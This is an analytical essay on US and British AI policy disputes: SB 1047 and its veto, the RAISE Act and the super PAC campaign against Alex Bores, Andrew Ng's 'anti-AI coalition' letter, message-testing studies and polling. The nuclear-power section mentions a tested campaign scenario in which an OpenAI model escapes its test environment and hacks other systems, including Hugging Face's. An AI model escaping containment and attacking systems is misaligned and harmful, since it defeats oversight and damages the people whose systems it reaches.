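Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required a company to certify its model's risks under penalty of perjury. But the warning was false because, as Wiener replied, perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so nobody commits it by failing to foresee something. Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that company officers would have to swear to vague predictions about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable, which would make the certificates useless.

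Wiener overstated his case as well. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but the final text also allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety. In an interview with Lawfare (2024), he explained some of the opposition by saying that "the tech industry does not want to be regulated". That remark is about opponents' motives and does not answer the objections Lofgren and Meta raised about open models.

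### Amendments, Anthropic and the veto

The specific objections led to changes in the bill. By the end of August, the legislature had removed the penalty of perjury and limited the shutdown duty to models that a developer controls. It had also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, a phrase Andreessen Horowitz had called too vague, with a duty to take "reasonable care". The firm had also worried that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public-records requests, and the final text exempted those reports.

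Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July and published a new assessment in August, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. It thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it was not certain and still found some provisions unclear. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) calls this tentative support. OpenAI and Meta could also have afforded to comply, yet both opposed the bill, which counts against calling Anthropic a bootlegger, Andreessen's term for a company that profits from regulation. If large developers had seen the bill as a way to shut out smaller rivals, more of them should have supported it.

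The bill's opponents also cited one another. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill informed" and cited Li and the members of Congress. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its own letter, according to *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to the campaign. Opposition grew during the campaign, but not enough to stop the bill in the legislature. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August it approved the amended version by 30 to 9, after the Assembly had voted 48 to 16 in favour, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

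Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned" and wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He gave two main reasons for refusing to sign:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
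- It applied strict standards to a large model even for "the most basic functions", and took no account of whether anyone was using the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Newsom's first reason, that the law would miss small models, was almost the reverse of the investors' complaint that it would reach small companies. He also mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

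Legislators amended the bill in response to particular complaints, and Newsom objected to its design, so "doomer" and similar labels had little effect on the official dispute. But a veto message need not include all of a governor's reasons, and pressure from the state's most valuable industry may have influenced Newsom more than the argument about thresholds. Fortune's reporter credited the venture capitalists with a "winning crusade". Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that by December Casado, one of the loudest of these investors, was saying he was tired of investors leading the debate. In a statement that the California State Senate published, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" and spoke of AI's growing potential for good as well as harm.

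Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept SB 1047's published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster. It left out the requirements for a shutdown capability and annual audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

### Leading the Future and the RAISE Act

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its other backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. A Politico article, *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), describes the network's model, a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two directors,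 also speaks for Fairshake. Fairshake targeted Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, before he lost his seat in 2024, and other politicians noticed.

The group said it would oppose candidates whose AI policies "stifle innovation", help China to gain global superiority or make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world, according to a Politico passage quoted in Encode AI's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. (Encode AI campaigns for AI safety laws.) The group also says it favours regulation, as long as Congress writes it rather than the states. Its stated objection is again to what policies do. But journalists commonly called the group "pro-AI", which makes anyone it attacks sound anti-AI. City & State's headline *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) explicitly names AI as Bores's opponent, although he was up against a super PAC.

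Bores's background makes him an unlikely enemy of AI. He has a master's degree in computer science, worked for Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and then for several startups, and ran for the state assembly in 2022 on the belief that "one person in Albany should know how tech works". His Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the New York legislature in June 2025. It required major AI companies to carry out safety checks and publish the results, to prevent disasters causing more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Bores had discussed the draft with the industry and removed its provision for outside audits.

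Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version at the end of the year. It requires large developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2026). Leading the Future accepted this version but continued to oppose Bores.

In November 2025, after Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan, Leading the Future named him as its first target. It said laws like his "would slow American progress" and let China win. Bores (2026) recalls that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the figure to at least $10 million.

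### What the advertisements said

Bores expected the group to attack him over something other than AI, because polls showed that voters wanted safety rules. He was mostly right.

The first advertisement, in December, did concern AI. It claimed that the RAISE Act would create a confusing mix of state laws, "CRUSH innovation", put New Yorkers out of work and still leave the public unprotected. The last claim suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to dislike safety rules as such. The advertisement then showed a newspaper report that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Hochul, and then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's disgraced donor, in prison clothes. "I think I put him in an orange jumpsuit," Vlasto told Politico.

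This was a weak example of the association claim. Bores had co-hosted a party where some of the guests belonged to a movement that a criminal had once given money to. Viewers would learn nothing from this about whether the RAISE Act was a good law.

The second advertisement, a 30-second spot about Bores's work at Palantir, ran in January, when immigration raids were leading the news. It said he had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency. Bores had worked at Palantir while it held a contract with the agency, but he said that he never worked on that contract and that he left because of the company's work for the agency. His lawyers demanded that the group stop making the claim. The attack was awkward because Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, was helping to finance the network behind it. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given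 to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big, the Democratic arm that paid for the advertisement.

By late January, Think Big had spent $326,000 on the Palantir advertisement and nearly $120,000 on the one about AI, according to City & State. In February, the network attacked Bores for taking donations from Palantir employees. During a televised debate in June, Think Big ran a commercial that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Of these four attacks, only the AI advertisement was mainly about AI policy.

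Vlasto used the label more freely with reporters. He told City & State that Bores wanted to appease his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", and Politico that Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* notes that other factions often use "AI Doomers" as a derisive name for effective altruists. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups did give Bores about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But employees of the major AI laboratories gave him another $364,000, and people who build AI for a living are unlikely to fund a campaign against it.

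Vlasto explained why the advertisement was about ICE: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." The group would presumably have used the word "doomer" on television if it had thought the word would lose Bores as many votes as "ICE".

Adam Billen of Encode AI thought the two early advertisements worked together. The first was meant to warn politicians that regulating AI would make them a target, and the second to show how much that could hurt. This would explain why Leading the Future carried on after accepting the amended RAISE Act. Billen is on the opposite side of the dispute from Leading the Future, but Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, also told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

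### Bores's answer and his own backers

Bores spent little time denying that he was a doomer and instead publicised the attacks. He told a workshop in Washington that when the super PAC threatened to spend millions against him for wanting "basic guardrails on AI", he forwarded the threat to his constituents. He thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the question of how to regulate AI so that it "benefits all of us". He also accused "AI oligarchs" of acting for profit and power.

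Other donors then began to spend on Bores's behalf. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, had founded Public First in November to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February. Carson said the group had already raised $30 million from non-profit organisations, and he denied that it was Anthropic's tool. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more.

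| Who spent | Main sources of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, and other technology investors | Against Bores | About $8 million |
| Public First and other groups that favour AI safety rules | Anthropic, Larsen and non-profit organisations | For Bores | About $19 million |
| A separate super PAC | Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher, another state assembly member | $10 million |

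Rogelberg gives the first two totals, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also reports Bloomberg's support for Lasher. Bores's allies therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, which complicates his description of himself as standing up to technology money. His supporters also labelled their opponents, in terms that suited a Democratic district. One advertisement used a robotic voice that introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors", and another, from Public First's affiliate, blamed "right-wing billionaires".

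His rivals criticized him over the money. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". This was imprecise, since Leading the Future's named backers were the Brockmans, not OpenAI itself. Bores answered that the contest was "one ideology versus another", between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. Carson likewise called it a fight between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters.

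### The result

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 percent, according to the Associated Press count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Schlossberg came a distant third.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the group's attacks may have helped him get as close as he did. Calvin, who had co-sponsored SB 1047 and now worked for Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the group intervened, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Nguyen (2026) had argued during the campaign that the attacks were turning a once-obscure assembly member into a "poster child" for AI safety regulation. Calvin is hardly neutral, and the $19 million that Bores's allies spent could explain his rise equally well,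 since nobody has separated its effect from that of the backlash.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who endorsed him for the seat, and Rogelberg reports that people expected him to beat Bores anyway. The candidates argued about President Trump, immigration raids and Israel as well as AI, and the district has the largest Jewish population in the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, voters ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Lasher won by four percentage points, so any of these factors could have decided the race, and there is no evidence that voters rejected Bores because they thought he was against AI.

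Voters are very unlikely to have chosen Lasher for being friendlier to the AI industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict AI's growth more directly than anything in that law. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way, because Lasher was "very good on AI issues too". Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

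## Andrew Ng's "anti-AI coalition" and what surveys show

In March 2026, while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, Andrew Ng warned readers of his newsletter about an "anti-AI coalition" that kept looking for arguments for slowing AI down. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, and now teaches AI and invests in AI startups. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), he was less troubled by people who fear superintelligence than by campaigners who choose their arguments based on opinion research.

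### Ng's letter

Ng wrote that he respects the "intellectual honesty" of anyone with a sincere concern about a specific effect of AI, including extinction, even though he deeply disagrees. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He said lobbyists and politicians then spread these messages, as do companies that want to shut out competitors or advertise the power of their technology.

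Ng conceded several of the harms are real. AI-enabled warfare alarms him, he wants efforts to limit AI's environmental impact to continue, and he called any job loss tragic. He also supports limits on harmful uses of AI. But he objected to one-sidedness. He thinks data centres are very efficient for the work they do and far better than the public believes. He also thinks companies that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. In *Seedance Makes a Splash*, another issue of his newsletter, he predicted a "jobapalooza" and hoped fears about jobs would fade as fears of extinction had.

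Evidence can settle these factual claims. But the point about efficiency doesn't address the concerns of many data-centre opponents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states that are organising against data-centre projects. They complain about water, electricity bills, noise and ruined landscapes, and a data centre that uses little energy per calculation can still be noisy.

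Ng said he considers an argument's merits, but also whether the group making it has a consistent position or just promotes "whatever concerns they think will sway the public". Inconsistency is some evidence that a campaigner is insincere, though not that the argument is wrong. Leading the Future would also fail Ng's test, because it attacked Bores over immigration enforcement.

### The British study

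Ng did not name the study behind his warning, but he credited a blog called AI Panic, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for the blog, lists her post on a study titled *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* This is almost certainly an experiment that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, published in March 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI in a randomised design, and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on the resulting index:

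| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers acted. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

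Ng was right that extinction did badly and the environment did well. He added that job losses and harm to children motivate people to act, but the British experiment is weaker support for that claim. Job losses scored in the middle, and the researchers did not test the case of children with AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Ng may have had a second study in mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs came first, then children, and extinction came last overall.

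Ng also wrote of the extinction argument that "our community beat it back", but neither study shows this. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. Sources also disagree on whether public concern about loss of control has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that Seismic Foundation surveys found that this concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach, who works for the foundation, and his co-authors describe it as steady at around 60 percent.

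The stated purpose of the British research partly supports Ng. In the project's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's director asked for $52,750 to close a "mobilization gap". Polls showed that majorities were worried about AI, he wrote, but there were no mass demonstrations. He promised evidence that safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately", and planned to draw lessons from past movements over nuclear technology, biotechnology and genetically modified crops. This would be unlikely to reassure Ng, who regards the fear of nuclear power as a disaster. But the researchers wanted to encourage participation in AI governance, and the petition asked for regulation, so they were looking for messages that would build support for rules rather than turn people against AI.

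Trippenbach and colleagues are just as open about wanting to mobilise the public. One of the two groups they recommend as an audience is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an unlikely audience for a campaign against technology. Ng's complaint fits another passage much better, where they note that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and that vivid stories of harm are therefore useful "regardless of how common they may be". They mention the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, as a case that may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are.

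Campaigners of every kind, including health charities, test their messages, and a message that tests well may also be true. But the tests measure effect, not accuracy, so a campaigner who relies on them alone will repeat a misleading claim as readily as a sound one. Ng is right to worry about that. Campaigning about jobs when one mainly fears extinction also raises a question of candour. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends roughly this approach, on the theory that a parent who starts with concerns about AI companions will come to understand the larger danger. If the parent's first worry is well founded, nobody has deceived her, but she may not know the organisation's main goal.

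Safety groups were testing messages before Ng's letter, and the practice continued after it. According to Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt had already criticised two groups for tests in which "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which the most persuasive case for "safety guardrails" began with jobs, data centres and harm to children and ended with catastrophe. Ng had correctly predicted a flood of such messages. Some groups ignored the research. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from Berkeley on a gathering where people who make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to warn their audiences that AI could wipe out humankind.

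People who want faster AI adoption do the same kind of work. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo, is subtitled "Winning the AI Argument in the UK" and devotes one chapter to persuading the public and another to persuading politicians.

Messages can also have less effect than people expect. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes an experiment in which researchers warned Americans that AI might automate jobs from nursing to software engineering within about two years. Most participants did not change their minds about what the government should do. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but people still worried much more about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

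### Whether there is a coalition

Some of the people Ng had in mind do work together. On 4 March 2026, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon joined progressives, labour unions and faith groups in announcing a declaration of 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They wanted to keep humans in charge, prevent concentrations of power and hold companies accountable, and accused Silicon Valley of deploying AI recklessly. This coalition is hard to call anti-AI, since its announcement also referred to AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish".

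The opposition to data centres is larger than the movement against extinction risk, and people who fear extinction do not lead it. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the two and suggests an alliance, arguing that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones". That sentence would confirm Ng's suspicions, but proposing a coalition implies that it does not yet exist.

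Ng's coalition also includes large AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free, open-source competitors. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) did report that Altman and Palantir CEO Alex Karp had both given bleak warnings about disruption. But these companies need data centres, which residents of small towns are trying to stop. The companies and the residents may frighten the same voters without sharing any goal.

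Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, has a better explanation of the public mood. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that "many different kinds of anxieties" had merged into "one sort of generalized opposition to AI". The anxieties include lost jobs, distrust of technology companies, anger at the influence of billionaires, environmental costs and, among students, uncertainty about which skills will still matter. He agrees with Ng that there is something like general opposition, but traces it to separate grievances that no campaign had to invent.

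These grievances vary with how people encounter AI. Narayanan said a programmer can ask it to find a bug, test the answer and keep control of the project, while an artist sees a prompt turn straight into a finished picture. He also warned of workplaces where employees watch over automated systems they can't really control and take the blame when something fails. A reply that suits one of these people may be useless to another, as a speech about AI and cancer research would be to an illustrator who has lost her clients.

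Narayanan's example shows that people can criticize AI without disliking it. He has written a book against what he calls AI snake oil, mainly systems meant to predict who will commit a crime or make a good employee. But he has also used AI to build about fifty learning apps for his children, and he thinks it "tragic" that public discussion leaves out how much AI can do for people. He believes technology has generally led to good outcomes, but "only because there were a lot of people worrying about what could go wrong".

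### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In the week of Ng's letter, the White House had proposed a national framework that would pre-empt state laws limiting AI development. Ng supported it, arguing that "anti-AI propaganda" had failed in Washington and moved to the states, and that one bad state law could hold AI back everywhere.

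A real problem behind this is that developers will not usually train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect make rules for the country.

The usual reply is that Congress has not passed a safety law for the most capable models, so pre-emption on its own would remove rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and leave nothing binding in their place. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government test advanced models, but the testing is voluntary. People can hold this view without being against AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and clearly not all 99 senators opposed AI. Some of them may have favoured pre-emption in another form, since the vote came after a compromise collapsed.

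The White House proposal would also do little about opposition to data centres, the most popular form of resistance. Those fights are largely about zoning, and the proposal leaves zoning to the states, which Ng noted with approval.

### Two histories of nuclear power

Ng warned that AI could be stifled as nuclear energy was. In his account, oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear power, overblown concern stifled it, and millions of people died early from air pollution caused by other fuels. Russell had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear power in 2019, when he said that accidents had curtailed the industry.

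Ng is right that nuclear power is comparatively safe. Per unit of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people, even counting deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The oil companies' role is less certain. In 1969, Robert Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped finance the founding of Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. This links an oil executive to the anti-nuclear movement, but it doesn't establish how many reactors were lost because of his gift.

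The two accounts overlap, because an accident can cause the fear. In 2011 Germany shut eight reactors within months of Fukushima, although no German reactor had failed. Russell could say that the eight reactors would have kept running without the accident. Ng could answer that the accident did not make the German reactors more dangerous, and that the Germans overreacted.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

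- **The timing of orders.** If accidents were the main cause, utilities should have stopped ordering reactors after them. In the United States they placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and had been cancelling earlier ones for several years as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. This counts against both men, at least for America, unless fear had already raised the costs.
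- **Differences between countries.** Chernobyl and Fukushima were news everywhere, but Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept most of its reactors and South Korea went on building. If the countries that gave it up already had stronger anti-nuclear movements, that would favour Ng, though a researcher would also have to allow for access to coal and gas.
- **The reasons for new safety rules.** Some of the rise in costs came from regulation. If most of the rules corrected faults that accidents had exposed, Russell's account gains. If most of them answered public alarm and made little difference to safety, Ng's does.

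Some evidence supports Russell on the last point. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to improve how operators ran their plants. The plants produced less than 60 percent of their full-power output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Better maintenance and commercial pressure also contributed, but attention to safety evidently did not stop the reactors from producing more.

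Both lessons can apply to AI, since a society can lose a useful technology through exaggerated fear or through a preventable disaster that makes the fear reasonable. Russell and Tegmark said in 2015 that local failures of control might damage public confidence. By the summer of 2026, the campaign messages that Engagious tested included such a failure, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

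### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that a majority in Pew's newest poll were more concerned than excited, and that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024.

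This question measures the balance of people's concern and excitement about AI, not what they want done about it. In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 U.S. adults, half were more concerned than excited and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned, but 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. The concerned and willing groups add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent of adults must have been in both, which is nearly half of the concerned group.

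The same arithmetic applies to regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll, published in autumn 2025, which found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think-tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, which wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. If both polls are accurate, at least 53 percent of Americans would accept both slower progress for the sake of rules and some help from AI. By Ng's standard, these people might be slowing AI down by how they vote.

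British surveys have produced a similar mixture. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* covers a study whose main sample was 2,000 people aged 16 and over, according to Simperl's *More fear than hope* (2026). Britain's science ministry, DSIT, asked about both benefits and worries in its 2025–26 survey. ITIF, the think-tank behind the Luddite Award, has no sympathy for alarm about AI. Its *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) publicised an older poll of more than 2,000 adults by Public First, a British research firm unrelated to the American group that supported Bores.

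| Survey | Who published or commissioned it | Signs of worry | Signs of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, 2025 | Pew Research Center | 50% more concerned than excited | 73% would accept at least a little everyday help from AI |
| King's, Britain, 2026 | King's College London | 41% afraid of AI; 48% would rather avoid it | 43% say they will use it, 26% that they won't |
| DSIT, Britain, 2025–26 | UK government | 74% concerned about inaccurate information | 47% name easier access to information or advice as a benefit |
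| Public First, Britain, 2024 | Center for Data Innovation, with ITIF promoting the results | 66% think higher unemployment likely | More likely than not to expect gains for themselves, the economy and society |

The respondents to ITIF's survey expected AI to cost jobs and also to make life better. This is awkward for the benefits claim.

People who use AI worry about it too. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*, Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, an investor in education companies. Excitement and hope had both fallen since the previous year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that excitement fell by 18 points and hopefulness by 11 among those who used AI every day, more than among other respondents. The attitude claim, that worry comes from fear of the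 unfamiliar, can't be true of all these young people.

The King's figures also contain the best evidence of real opposition to AI. About a quarter of the British public say they won't use AI, and 24 percent think it is positive for humanity, while 39 percent disagree. Some of these people would probably prefer a world without AI and could fairly be called "anti-AI". But people can refuse to use a chatbot without wanting to forbid it to everyone else. Pollsters rarely ask whether society should give up AI altogether, so we don't know with any confidence how many people hold that view.

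Opposition to local data centres is much more common. In a Gallup poll of May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Such opposition can slow AI considerably, whatever the neighbours think of the technology. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026. The effect claim is strong here, and Ng has better grounds for concern about opposition to data centres than about any message on extinction.

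Sponsors may influence the questions, so it helps that organisations with opposite aims report similar results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, announced in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of its development. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, but its *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports a poll with Ipsos in which 39 percent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent as an opportunity. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, YouGov asked British adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including child safety and health data, and they chose safety on all six. The Minderoo Foundation, a partner in that research, says in its summary there that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop".

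A forced choice like this makes people's views look more one-sided than they are, and other wordings produce more positive answers. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked an online sample of Americans about AI's impact on their own lives and on society. The responses were generally positive. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), funded by the John Templeton Foundation and two Wisconsin research bodies, found that American adults had mixed views.

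### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know the technology better than the public and mostly expect more from it. In surveys that Pew conducted in 2024 and Stanford's annual report cited in 2026, 84 percent of AI experts and 44 percent of the American public expected AI to benefit medical care over the next twenty years. The Next Web reports that 69 percent of the experts and 21 percent of the public expected it to benefit the economy. If people worried about AI mainly because they failed to see its benefits, these experts should have almost no worries about it.

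In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Bengio took his figure of 5 percent from this survey. AI Impacts asked the researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities adding up to 100 percent to five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

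About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, something like extinction. So about a third of all respondents held both views. If seeing such a risk counts as being "anti-AI", the label applies to people who build AI for a living and expect it to do good.

Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The estimates are also guesses about an unprecedented event. But the survey is still good evidence that the two opinions are compatible, because many respondents held both.

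The survey also found that many researchers wanted more safety research without wanting AI progress to slow down. About 70 percent thought society should give safety research a higher priority than it had. About 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current speed.

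MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a newer study, surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These figures are more alarming than those of AI Impacts but not comparable with them, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and the experts judged each risk separately. The figures also don't measure how much good the experts expect. AI Impacts asked about both good and bad outcomes, and even among the researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good ones at least a 5 percent chance.

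## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the groups that want AI stopped

Researchers whom critics call anti-AI can reply that they have spent their careers building AI, but that reply does not help groups that want companies to stop building the most advanced AI. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man with attempting to murder Sam Altman. The man had posted on the public forum of one such group, PauseAI, and a White House adviser put part of the blame on "doomers".

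### What the groups want to stop

In March 2023, seven years after its president denied wanting to slow AI research, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. If laboratories would not agree to it, the signatories wanted governments to impose it. They wrote that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", and they looked forward to an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. None of the leading laboratories paused. Musk, who signed the letter, started his own AI company the same year.

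PauseAI took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. Meindertsma told Rumage that a treaty should pause the race "until we know how to retain control". He also complained that the European Union's AI Act dealt mainly with how people use AI. He wanted rules on training that could prevent superintelligence. He therefore wants to stop the next generation of models rather than today's chatbots. On its website, PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal.

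A protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and sums up the demand as "CEOs should commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too". A company that made this promise would not have to pause until its rivals agreed to do the same. One protester's sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", which suggests that its carrier tolerated today's AI. Another read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", referring to the chips that AI runs on, and its carrier may well have opposed the technology itself.

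The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon signed it. The signatories would lift the prohibition only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the prohibition would stay in place if most people did not want superintelligence, even after scientists had agreed that it was safe. The signatories did not say how to measure a consensus, so the ban could last indefinitely. It is fair to call them opponents of superintelligence, at least for now. But they begin their statement by saying that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and the prohibition would not cover those tools.

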